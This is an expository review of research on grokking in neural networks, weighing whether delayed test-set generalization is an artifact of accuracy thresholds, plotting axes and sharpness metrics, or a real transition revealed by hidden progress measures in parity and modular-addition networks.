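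The threshold in the accuracy metric does have an effect here. Test accuracy stayed flat early on while test loss was changing, because accuracy was already near zero and had little room to fall as the answers got worse. (According to one sentence in the appendix, test loss decreased during memorization, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the explanation.) But the same threshold applied to the training and test questions. Training and test accuracy each became high at about the same loss, and test loss reached that level 1,000 to 2,000 epochs after training loss did, so the delay in test accuracy reflects a delay in test loss.

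This is a mild case of grokking, since the test curve takes at most twice as long as the training curve. In the division run, it took about a thousand times as long. The test set is also tiny. Kumar and colleagues list settings of addition modulo 23 with 90 percent of the pairs used for training, which leaves only about 53 test questions, so each one changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points. An accuracy curve drawn from so few questions would look jumpy whatever the network did. The loss curve doesn't have this problem, though it is noisier than in the larger experiments.

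For most of their paper they leave accuracy out altogether and study a task with numerical answers. The network receives a list of random numbers x, and the correct output is

y = ½(β·x)²,

where β is a fixed list of weights that the network has to discover. Training error falls first while test error rises, and test error falls only after another 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. Kumar and colleagues can explain the rise because they split the test error into three terms. One of these is the error from any part of the network's output that is linear in x. The correct output is the same for x and −x, whereas a linear function changes sign, so a linear part cannot help on new inputs. The network nevertheless begins by fitting its limited training data partly with a linear function. The rise in test error comes from that term, and the later fall comes as the network's weights line up with β. No answer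 in this experiment is ever marked right or wrong.

### A regression task where the threshold matters

Other tasks with numerical answers support the critique. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained a student network in *Omnigrok* to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network of the same design, with five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. They used 100 examples each for training and testing. To imitate a classification task, they counted an answer as right if its error was below 0.01. With initial weights twice the usual size and a little weight decay, the student became accurate on the training data quickly and on the test data much later.

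Kumar and colleagues repeated the task and plotted accuracy for a single run at several cut-offs. The run appeared to grok at some cut-offs and not at others. The two loss curves, which do not depend on a cut-off, fell together, and the researchers call these curves "entirely unremarkable". They consider the grokking in this task a mirage created by choosing a cut-off that produces a striking graph.

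In the linear student that Levi and colleagues solved, a stricter cut-off delayed both accuracy curves by nearly the same amount because both losses fell at the same steady exponential rate. The cut-off can affect the gap between the curves much more if both losses fall quickly at first and slowly afterwards. In a hypothetical run, training loss falls from 1 to 0.003 and test loss from 1 to 0.03 by step 1,000, and both then halve every 5,000 steps. If answers count as right once the loss is below 0.1, both losses reach the cut-off within the first 1,000 steps. If the cut-off is 0.01, training loss reaches it before step 1,000 and test loss at about step 8,900. On a linear vertical axis, the two losses would look almost identical from step 1,000 onward.

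The example also suggests that "mirage" is too strong. Some cut-offs separate the training and test accuracy curves, which could not happen if errors on training and test examples had the same distribution. The errors therefore differ, even if the gap looks small next to the initial loss. Liu and colleagues also found evidence of a separate slow process. As they varied weight decay from 0.03 to 1, the number of steps to 95 percent training accuracy did not change, but the number of steps to 95 percent test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay. They kept the cut-off at 0.01 throughout, so it cannot explain why the two times responded differently. Whether the lag should be called grokking still depends on the cut-off.

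Kumar and colleagues are inconsistent about this task. In another appendix, they count its loss curves as grokking because generalization is delayed. They also cite the task as support for their theory, using accuracy curves with a cut-off of 0.001.

Numerical tasks can show a real late drop in test loss, without any cut-off in the metric. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced one in a network trained on 200 molecules to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's cloud of electrons. Test loss dropped sharply near step 10^4 when they made the initial weights three times the usual size, but not when they used ordinary initial weights.

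### Does grokking in loss imply grokking in accuracy?

Kumar and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that grokking in loss is a stronger condition than grokking in accuracy. A run can grok in accuracy without grokking in loss, as the student-teacher task shows, but they claim that the reverse cannot happen.

Half of that claim can be proved for classification, namely that a test loss ending near zero guarantees high final accuracy. When a network answers a question wrongly, it has given the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that question is at least 0.69. If average test loss is 0.01, at most 1.4 percent of the answers can be wrong. The same argument works for squared error, where the loss on a wrong answer is at least 0.5 when summed over the outputs.

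A network can grok in loss without first having low test accuracy. This happens in the model that Gning and Dohmatob solved, which has one faint useful feature and many noise features. Suppose the network starts with the useful feature half learned and no weight on the noise, and there are half as many noise features as training examples. According to the model's formulas, the test loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 as the network fits the noise, while the training loss halves. Both losses later go to zero, which satisfies the definition of grokking in loss. However, test accuracy starts at 100 percent, dips to 84 percent and recovers, so it is never near chance, and training accuracy stays above 99 percent throughout.

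Test loss can also fall late in training without ending near zero. A network trained with weight decay could reduce its cross-entropy from 9.7 to 4.8 by halving its logits, as in the table, without answering any more questions correctly. Grokking in loss therefore implies grokking in accuracy only if test loss ends close to zero and accuracy was poor during the plateau. Both conditions hold for the networks that learned modular addition, but researchers know that accuracy was poor during the plateau only because they recorded it.

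### Removing the delay while keeping the metric

Another way to test whether accuracy creates the delay is to keep the metric and change the training. Prieto and colleagues built an optimizer that discards the part of each update that only scales up the logits. On addition modulo 113, networks trained with it generalized quickly, without the usual period of overfitting. In a separate experiment, they represented each number as a random list of 14 binary digits instead of the usual list of 113 digits with a single 1. This made the training data harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together. Nanda and colleagues had already found that with enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappears. Both losses still decline sharply some way into training, so a continuous metric can change abruptly even when test performance doesn't lag behind training performance.

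All these networks were tested on the same kind of question, with the same scoring rule, as networks that grok. If the rule alone caused the delay, these networks should have shown it too.

The optimizer experiment also shows that cross-entropy is both a score and the quantity that training minimizes. It exaggerates how badly an overconfident network is doing, which a different score would correct. But minimizing it also makes the logits grow, and re-scoring the outputs afterwards cannot undo the effect on what the network learns. Prieto and colleagues argue that this growth explains the delay. Their experiments support that for networks trained with cross-entropy, but the networks trained with squared error also generalized late, so logit growth cannot be the only cause.

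Logit growth can even prevent grokking, through rounding. Computers usually store these numbers in a format in which adding anything smaller than 2^-23 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the correct logit leads the others by more than about 16, the other logits' contribution to the softmax sum starts to vanish. The computed loss then becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient the optimizer uses to adjust the correct answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues found that generalization stopped when this happened to a large share of the training examples. With little training data, it happened before test accuracy had improved at all, so the network appeared unable to generalize. More precise arithmetic delayed the point at which generalization stopped. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits let the networks grok without weight decay.

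Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, repair the same error and a related one in the standard code. The repair speeds up grokking in networks with weight decay and eliminates "slingshots", sudden explosions of the training loss that earlier researchers had linked to grokking. Some features of published loss curves may therefore come from these arithmetic errors, which neither side of the dispute about metrics had considered. Barron and colleagues also find that after memorization, weight decay and a small constant in the optimizer together limit how far the logits grow. This might be why test loss stayed flat in the addition networks, which had strong weight decay, and climbed for so long in the division run, which had none. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

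### Are the loss plots less remarkable?

Jeffares and van der Schaar, citing Kumar and colleagues, attribute much of grokking's striking appearance to the choice of metric. They describe standard loss plots as "less remarkable".

The description fits the student-teacher regression but not the rest of the cited work, where the loss curves for modular addition and the quadratic function both fall late in training. Kumar and colleagues agree with Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that hard thresholds are misleading, so they study loss, and they still find grokking.

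In the division run, the loss curve is arguably stranger than the accuracy curve. Test accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises, while test loss gets worse over a thousandfold increase in training steps before it recovers. Power and colleagues regard this second descent of the loss as unusual, though they note that practitioners are used to small gains in accuracy after test loss stops improving. The common practice of stopping training when test loss starts to rise would have ended this run near step 100.

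Jeffares and van der Schaar make a stronger case for their larger argument, that grokking rarely matters in practice. It appears mostly in small algorithmic tasks, and researchers have generally had to increase the initial weights to produce it on other kinds of data, as in the experiment with molecules. But even if grokking is rare and contrived, that doesn't make it a product of the scoring rule.

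## Rescaling the axes and measuring sharpness

Even when grokking still appears under a different metric, much of its steepness can come from the choice of axes. Researchers often plot training time on a logarithmic axis because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the delay can span orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase on this axis is called a decade.

Since rescaling an axis keeps the points in the same order, it cannot create or remove a delay or a reversal. It can change abruptness, because it changes the slope at every point. With natural logarithms,

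slope on a logarithmic axis = t × slope on a linear axis,

where t is the time since training began. The multiplier grows along the curve, so a late rise looks steeper than an early one that took the same number of steps. Even a rise at a perfectly steady pace seems to accelerate. If accuracy climbs evenly from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000, it has covered only 24 percent of the climb halfway across that decade.

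### Two runs on two time axes

The division run of Power and colleagues and the main addition run of Nanda and colleagues respond differently to a change of axis.

| | Division run, test accuracy | Addition run, test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Change begins | about step 10^5 | epoch 9,400 |
| Change ends | about step 10^6 | epoch 14,000 |
| Share of a linear axis | 90% | 11.5% |
| Width on a logarithmic axis | 1 decade | 0.17 decades |
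| End time divided by start time | 10 | 1.5 |

These readings are rough, especially the round powers of ten for the division run, because they come from the two papers' captions and text rather than raw data. The two epochs in the addition run mark the start and end of a training phase that Nanda and colleagues identified from several curves.

On these figures, the suddenness of the division run depends on the axis, while the drop in the addition run is short on both.

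The share of a linear axis that a transition fills also depends on when the researchers stopped training. Power and colleagues ended their run about when test accuracy reached its maximum. If they had continued to 10^7 steps, the same rise would have filled 9 percent of the axis. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped at epoch 14,000, their drop in loss would have filled 33 percent. Dividing the transition's end time by its start time avoids this problem and gives the same result in steps as in epochs. By that measure, too, the addition run changed more abruptly, although this compares a fall in loss with a rise in accuracy.

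The right axis depends on the question. A linear axis shows how much computation each part of training used, and in the division run the rise used nine tenths of it. A logarithmic axis is better for comparing a delay of a thousand steps with one of a million.

### The vertical axis

Davies and colleagues plotted the accuracy, the logarithm of accuracy, and the loss for one training run on division. On the accuracy plot, the test curve looks almost flat before its late climb. The logarithmic plot shows a small early rise and fall, and the loss plot shows a much larger reversal.

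The early rise comes from learning that 0 divided by anything is 0. These questions make up 1/97 of the table, so a network that answers all of them correctly and guesses on the rest scores about 2 percent, twice the chance level. That rise is one point on a 100-point axis, but 15 percent of the height of a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 100 percent. If the network then gets every other question wrong, its accuracy falls back to 1/97, so a network that has learned this rule can still have a test accuracy exactly at chance.

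The logarithmic axis did not create this bump, because stretching an axis cannot put a dip into a steadily rising curve. It does enlarge random fluctuations near the bottom, but the original division run had 4,656 test questions, so a rise of one percentage point is about seven times the random error of guessing. The axis also makes the late jump look gentler, since it gives the rise from 1 to 10 percent as much height as the rise from 10 to 100 percent.

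The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis also affects how sharp a fall in loss looks. In the addition run, test loss ended 7.3 decades (factors of ten) below 4.73, the value for uniform guessing. By the time loss reaches 0.047, it has covered 99 percent of the fall on a linear axis but only 2 of the 7.3 decades on a logarithmic one. If the remaining decades take much longer, the fall will look abrupt on the linear plot and gradual on the logarithmic plot.

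### Model size on the horizontal axis

When the horizontal axis shows model size instead of training time, each point is a separately trained network. Davies and colleagues' model-wise grokking appears on such a graph in both accuracy and loss. Test accuracy rose at a larger embedding width (the number of values that represent each symbol) than training accuracy did. The researchers smoothed the curves with a Gaussian filter, which averages each point with its neighbors. Smoothing makes a real jump look more gradual, so the curves are a poor guide to abruptness.

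Davies and colleagues explain both versions with a model in which a network learns several patterns at different speeds. The share of training examples that pattern i classifies correctly is

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + exp(−α_i(t − b_i))),

where γ_i is the pattern's final share, α_i its learning speed and b_i the time at which it is half learned. Suppose that one pattern memorizes and is useless on new questions, while a slower one generalizes perfectly and takes precedence wherever both apply. Test accuracy then equals the second pattern's p(t). If γ is 1, accuracy reaches 50 percent at time b and rises from 10 to 90 percent in 4.4/α steps.

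Delay and abruptness are separate inputs to the model. It can reproduce a late jump, but it doesn't explain why the jump is steep, because α is chosen by hand. Davies and colleagues propose that model size can play the role of t, and their width experiment supports this for one task.

Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* plots the delay itself against model size. On modular division, the smallest transformers never learn the task within the training budget. Somewhat larger ones generalize without a delay, and still larger ones grok. Song and Ye attribute this pattern to the relative speeds of memorization and generalization. They measured how long each network took to generalize on division and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of data with random answers. Memorization sped up more with size than generalization did. Consistent grokking began near the size at which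 the two times crossed, though with a systematic offset.

Capacity alone cannot explain where grokking begins. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to store its training answers for division modulo 113, yet some networks with enough capacity generalized immediately. From their fitted curves, Song and Ye also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168, and none of the sizes they tried at 197 and 199 grokked consistently.

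The accuracy thresholds were the same for every network size, so they alone cannot explain why a delay appears in large networks but not in smaller ones. The exact network size at which the delay begins is less certain. The reported value is the smallest size tested at which all ten runs showed a delay, so testing more closely spaced sizes could change it.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* shows that an algorithmic task can resemble an emergent ability, with accuracy rising only in large networks. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 3,000 modular additions and 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers, which the networks could only memorize. Validation accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn addition alone. When the researchers assigned the two tasks to separate parts of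 the feed-forward layers, smaller networks learned addition too.

Their graph uses validation accuracy alone, so it cannot show whether the loss on addition was improving in the smaller networks. It also reports the best of three runs at each size. If a single run succeeds with probability q, the best of three succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)³.

When q is 0.2, this is 49 percent, and when q is 0.5, it is 88 percent. The plotted rise therefore comes earlier and looks steeper than a rise in average accuracy would. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024, about a 2,000-fold difference in the layers' parameters. If the comparison is with the smallest network, the ability appeared near the top of this range, where few larger sizes could show the shape of the rise.

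Huang and colleagues averaged accuracy over 11 seeds in their experiments on addition alone. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy first increased with network size, then dropped to zero at widths between 24 and 40, and partly recovered in larger networks. With 4,000 or more examples, it rose without a dip. Stretching the size axis could not produce or remove the dip.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

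Instead of judging steepness by eye, one can measure it. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same S-shaped curve to training accuracy and test accuracy:

A(t) = a·Erf(s(t − t*)) + b.

Here t* is the time at which accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values, and s determines how sharply accuracy rises. The function Erf runs from −1 to 1, so a is half the range of accuracies and b is the midpoint of that range. The paper's general formula for a and b is wrong, but the values used in its experiments are right. Fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than finding the first measurement above a threshold, but t* still depends on a threshold, which is halfway accuracy.

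Miller and colleagues then calculate three quantities, with the subscripts "test" and "train" marking the two curves:

relative gap m = t*_test / t*_train − 1,

relative sharpness = s_test / s_train,

absolute sharpness = 2a·s_test / √π.

The relative gap is the delay divided by the time to training success. Absolute sharpness is the steepest slope of test accuracy, in accuracy per epoch.

They applied these measures to the linear student-teacher model of Levi and colleagues and to a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contained an even or odd number of ones. In the second experiment, they lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits to each input. In both experiments, relative and absolute sharpness fell as the relative delay grew, contrary to the impression that typical grokking plots give.

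For the bit-counting network, Miller and colleagues suggest that a slow pressure toward simpler solutions dominates the later rises. They note that this cannot explain the linear model, which has no such pressure.

### The same result on a logarithmic axis

The fit uses ordinary, linear time. On a logarithmic axis each slope is multiplied by its own t*, so the ratio of the two slopes becomes

relative sharpness × (1 + m).

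A rise can therefore be less sharp than the training rise on one axis and sharper on the other. We can use the linear model to calculate sharpness on both axes. The table uses the approximate late-time formula for training loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and Miller and colleagues' accuracy threshold of ε = 10^-10. As before, λ is the number of weights per training example.

| λ | Relative gap | Test slope / training slope, linear axis | Test slope / training slope, logarithmic axis |
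|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.6 | 0.77 | 2.8 |

In the linear model, as the gap grows, the test rise becomes less sharp relative to the training rise on a linear axis, but sharper on the logarithmic axis that most grokking plots use. Miller and colleagues' finding is correct for the linear axis they used. For the bit-counting network, the result on a logarithmic axis would depend on whether relative sharpness on a linear axis falls faster than 1/(1 + m).

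Absolute sharpness has a different weakness. It falls about 3,300-fold between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99, mostly because the whole of training slows down. Halfway accuracy always occurs at the same loss, about 2.2ε, so the slope of the loss curve at that point can differ only if the loss is shrinking at a different percentage rate. That rate is lower when λ is close to 1. Miller and colleagues offer a rough explanation in which the loss curve flattens as time passes, but the passage of time alone would not change the slope at a fixed loss.

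### A range of λ that cannot be right

Miller and colleagues define λ as the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and state that they varied it between 1.003 and 1.1 in the linear model. Levi and colleagues use the same definition. When λ is above 1, there are too few examples to determine all the weights, so the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/λ.

At λ = 1.003 that floor is 0.003. With ε = 10^-10, test accuracy could never exceed about 0.015 percent, and the limit would be even lower at λ = 1.1, so there would be no rise in test accuracy to fit.

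The reported values may be the inverse ratio, examples divided by dimensions, in which case λ ran from about 0.91 to 0.997. Or the calculation may have left out the floor when deriving the test loss from the training loss. The late-time formulas depend on λ mainly through (1 − √λ)², which is nearly the same for 1.003 and 1/1.003, so the trend probably holds either way, although the range as printed does not describe runs that grokked.

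### The emergence score and the spacing of measurements

Schaeffer and colleagues searched for sudden improvements using BIG-Bench's emergence score, which compares the overall change in performance with the typical change between neighboring measurements. The score depends on the order of the model sizes but not their values, so switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis leaves it unchanged. The same switch would change the sharpness obtained from the Erf fit.

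The emergence score depends heavily on how many measurements there are and where they fall. If performance rises in a straight line, four evenly spaced measurements give a score of 3 and 101 measurements give a score of 100, even though the curve is equally smooth in both cases.

BIG-Bench introduced the score for model size, but applying it to training time shows the effect of the spacing of measurements. In an idealized division run, test accuracy stays at 1 percent until step 10^5 and then rises evenly to 100 percent at step 10^6. Measurements every 10,000 steps give 100 intervals, 90 of them within the rise. The typical change per interval is 1.1 percentage points, so the score is about 90.

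Measuring the same run ten times per decade over six decades puts only 10 of the 60 intervals within the rise, so the median change reflects random fluctuation in the flat part. With 4,656 test questions and independent fluctuations, the median change is about 0.18 percentage points, which gives a score of roughly 560. Logarithmic spacing thus makes the run look six times as "emergent", though the run and the metric are unchanged. A larger test set would raise the score further by reducing the fluctuations.

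The Erf fit handles closely spaced measurements better. Once enough of them fall within the rise, adding more makes the estimate of s more precise without steadily raising it. But with few measurements, the fit can fail too. An Erf curve takes 1.8/s time units to go from 10 to 90 percent of its rise. If no measurement falls within that stretch, any larger value of s fits equally well, so the data give only a lower limit on sharpness.

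Logarithmic spacing makes this more likely for late transitions. With ten measurements per decade, measurements just after epoch 10,000 are about 2,600 epochs apart, so only one or two would fall within the 4,600-epoch drop in the addition run. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested differ in size by a factor of 26. On a logarithmic axis, that gap is more than eight times as wide as the drop.

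Denser spacing does not help if each curve comes from a single random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used BIG-Bench's measures of sudden and steady improvement to pick out the seeds with the most abrupt and the most even curves on a counting task. Each curve joins networks of different sizes that share a seed number, but the same number produces unrelated starting weights at each size, so a high score for one curve may reflect which runs happened to succeed.

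### Does the change become sharper in larger tasks?

To decide whether a steep curve marks a phase transition, physicists check whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows, rather than relying on the slope alone. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, apply this test to modular addition and argue that fitting an S-shaped curve to one run is far from enough.

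They kept the transformer fixed and varied the modulus p, which served as the size of the system. For each p they trained networks on different fractions of the addition table, with 50 seeds per setting. At the end of training they measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions:

m = log(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others).

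This m, which is unrelated to Miller and colleagues' relative gap, is continuous and does not depend on whether any answer is right. As p increased, m changed from low to high over a narrower range of training fractions.

To locate the boundary, Bi and colleagues calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets denote averages over seeds. If there is a true transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. In the first set of experiments they crossed near 0.39, with a spread of 0.057. Variation between seeds also peaked more strongly at larger p, and a power law fitted that growth better than a curve that leveled off. This is evidence against a merely smooth change, though Bi and colleagues tested only one simple formula for leveling off.

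They then spaced the training fractions 0.01 apart between 0.36 and 0.46 and added larger moduli, up to 397. The spread of the crossings shrank to 0.019, and the statistical preference for the power law increased. The estimated boundary moved to 0.418, a shift larger than the new spread.

The denser experiments also changed the evidence about the kind of transition. The minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p, fell from about 0 to −0.67. A negative value suggests a jump between two distinct states, whereas the earlier value had favored a continuous change. But the seeds did not separate into two groups, as they should if two states coexist, so Bi and colleagues leave the question open. They changed the moduli as well as the spacing, so finer sampling may not be the only reason for the new result.

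Their sharpening also appears as the amount of training data varies, in a comparison of networks that have finished training. It concerns how much extra data separates networks that end up organized from those that do not. Even if that boundary is sharp, test accuracy could still rise slowly within each run, so the sharpening does not show how abruptly a single network groks.

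## Gradual change inside the network before the test score moves

Nearly all the metrics so far score a network's answers. Another argument against sudden grokking is based on the weights and activations that produce those answers. In several networks, researchers have found internal quantities, which they call progress measures, that change for thousands of steps while test accuracy and test loss stay flat. If the network was approaching the solution during those steps, the jump in its test score might be an illusion.

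### Learning parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced progress measures using a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the numbers at k fixed positions, and the network has to learn which positions those are. With 50 numbers and 3 relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

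In this puzzle, a network that has found two of the three positions but picked a wrong third makes predictions no better than coin tosses, because the number in the missed position flips the sign of the product half the time.

Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks, small transformers and even single neurons on this task. In almost every design, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. The loss did the same, so replacing accuracy with a continuous score does not remove the sudden change.

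Training does not seem to find the right positions by random search. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, but in a million runs none succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network received.

A better explanation is that the weights on the relevant positions grew gradually while the loss was flat, and the loss began to fall only when they had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues compare each weight to a random walk. The examples push every weight at random, but they also push the relevant weights slightly in one direction. After t steps, the random pushes have moved a weight by roughly σ√t and the steady push has moved it by βt. If β is one hundredth of σ, the steady push takes 10,000 steps to match the random movement.

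Their progress measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

It rose clearly above what purely random walks would produce, even while the loss showed nothing.

### A plateau in the loss that one can calculate

Barak and colleagues also analyze a simplified network in which the plateau follows from a short equation. The network divides the inputs into k groups, each with one relevant position. It takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the k sums together. If all weights start at 1 and training uses the average over all possible inputs, only the relevant weights change. They all have the same value v, which obeys

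dv/dt = v^(k−1).

Each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the product of the others, so growth accelerates. With k = 4 relevant weights, each has the value v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. The loss in this analysis is −v⁴. Accuracy depends on how v compares with the combined noise from the irrelevant inputs. The table gives approximate values for groups of 100 inputs.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight v | Loss | Accuracy |
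|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| 75% | 2 | −16 | 50% |
| 96% | 5 | −625 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | −10,000 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 20 | −160,000 | 92% |

The network's accuracy stays at or below 51 percent for about 96 percent of training. Barak and colleagues prove that this share of training approaches 100 percent as the groups get larger, provided k is at least 3. The loss falls just as abruptly, even though it has no threshold.

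In this model too, the relevant weight grows unevenly, taking three quarters of the time to go from 1 to 2 and the remaining quarter to go from 2 to infinity. The change is gradual only in the sense that it starts immediately.

The plateau does not always occur. In very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power, error declined from the start of training when each step used many examples. The task and accuracy metric were the same as in the other experiments, so the metric alone does not create the plateau.

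Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so there was no training set to memorize and therefore no grokking in the usual sense. A network of 100 hidden units did grok when trained on a limited training set with suitable weight decay. However, the published plots of the growing weights come from the runs with fresh examples. They explain a plateau and plausibly also explain the delay after memorization, though less directly.

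### The algorithm in the addition network

Nanda and colleagues looked for hidden progress in their transformer, which had grokked addition modulo 113. They first worked out how the trained network adds.

It treats numbers as positions on a circle. To add a and b, it rotates by an angle proportional to a and then by one proportional to b. The score (logit) it gives to each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms

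cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term is largest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network uses five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score 1 and the next best 0.9985. With five equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and the next best 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

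Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they removed all but the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the other frequencies had been slightly harmful. When they removed the directions in the network's activity that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

Applying the same alterations to earlier versions of the network gives two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies and a constant term. It measures how well the network would do using only the rotation algorithm. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do without that algorithm.

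| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation. During the middle phase, the network comes to rely on the rotation circuit even for training questions it had already memorized. Its training loss doesn't show this, because the answers are right either way. In the last phase, weight decay removes the memorized answers, which need larger weights than the rotation circuit does.

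A circuit can favor the correct answer while the network still fails the test. Suppose that on a new question the circuit puts the correct answer 5 logits above each of the other 112, but leftover memorization adds 12 logits to one wrong answer. The network chooses that wrong answer, and its cross-entropy is about 7. Deleting the memorized part would make the network answer correctly and lower its cross-entropy to about 0.56.

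The ordinary test loss still drops suddenly during cleanup, and some internal quantities also change suddenly. The sum of squared weights, which had been falling smoothly, starts to fall sharply, while a measure of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies rises. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift, which describes the construction of the circuit well but the removal of the memorized answers less well.

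### Extension to other groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, show that the rotation algorithm is one case of a more general method. It works for any finite group, meaning a finite set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians can represent each operation a by a matrix ρ(a) such that multiplying matrices matches combining operations:

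ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

The network multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c equals ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine in Nanda and colleagues' formula.

The main network learned two of the available representations for rearranging five objects. The sign representation records only whether an arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which is enough to rule out half of the 120 answers. The standard representation has a trace equal to the number of objects left in place, minus one. When the two are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.

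Chughtai and colleagues agree with Nanda and colleagues that networks make continuous progress toward the general algorithm. But they also report that this network learned each representation suddenly, at about the same time in all three weight matrices they examined. The sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000.

### Two senses of "explained away"

In the essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares these results with Schaeffer and colleagues' critique and writes that the parity paper "showed something similar". Both papers do find gradual change behind an abrupt curve, but in different places.

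Schaeffer and colleagues keep the model's answers the same and change how they are scored. When GPT-3's arithmetic improves steadily by edit distance, anyone who reads the answers can see the improvement in the digits the model wrote, so the jump in exact match is a misleading description of those answers.

A progress measure inspects the network or alters it. Restricted loss, for example, is measured on a modified network with its memorized answers removed. At epoch 9,000, the original network gets most new addition questions wrong, and its cross-entropy loss on them is high. Shortly afterwards, it answers them correctly. The change in the network's behavior is therefore real and fairly quick, even though its cause built up over 8,000 epochs.

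Gradual change inside the network can explain where a new ability came from without showing that its sudden appearance was an illusion. Similarly, the steady rise in a kettle's temperature explains why the water boils, but the boiling is still real. The delay in grokking is real too, and the progress measures help explain why good test performance arrives so late.

The literature often conflates the two senses. Nanda and colleagues define hidden progress measures as metrics that change more smoothly than the visible jump, precede it and are causally linked to it. One of their examples is cross-entropy, which re-scores a language model's outputs and falls smoothly even when the benchmark score jumps, though they add that it cannot explain why the jump happens. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that surprising jumps are a reason to find better measures of the "true, steady, underlying improvement".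 That wording treats the internal quantity as the real performance and the test score as a poor measure of it. But while a network is still answering wrongly, the test score describes its performance better.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted loss only after training, because they needed the finished network to identify the key frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers analyze the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

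A quantity chosen in hindsight because it starts high and ends low has to fall at some point during training, so the informative result is that restricted loss fell before test loss did. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from the 56 available, and a search through all of them might turn up a set that happened to fall early. But Nanda and colleagues chose their frequencies from the final weights, not by searching for a smooth curve, and deleting those frequencies ruined the network's performance.

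A smooth curve by itself proves very little. In the simplified parity network with k = 4, the relevant weight v shoots up at the end, but 1/v² falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The same weights therefore make learning look steady in a plot of 1/v² and explosive in a plot of v⁴. Barak and colleagues point out that "many trivial progress measures exist". Their definition requires only that a measure help predict the remaining time to success. For example, if a program tries every possible set of positions in a fixed order, the number of sets tried so far qualifies, even though the program has learned nothing until it reaches the right one.

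A useful measure, unlike a trivial one, passes a comparison it could have failed. Barak and colleagues tested the weight-movement measure this way by also computing it during training on pure noise, where it behaved differently. The measure also takes the maximum over all weights, so computing it does not require knowing which positions matter. Restricted loss is harder to check this way. A network that never generalizes has no finished circuit from which to read the key frequencies, so nobody can say how often restricted loss would fall in runs that never grok.

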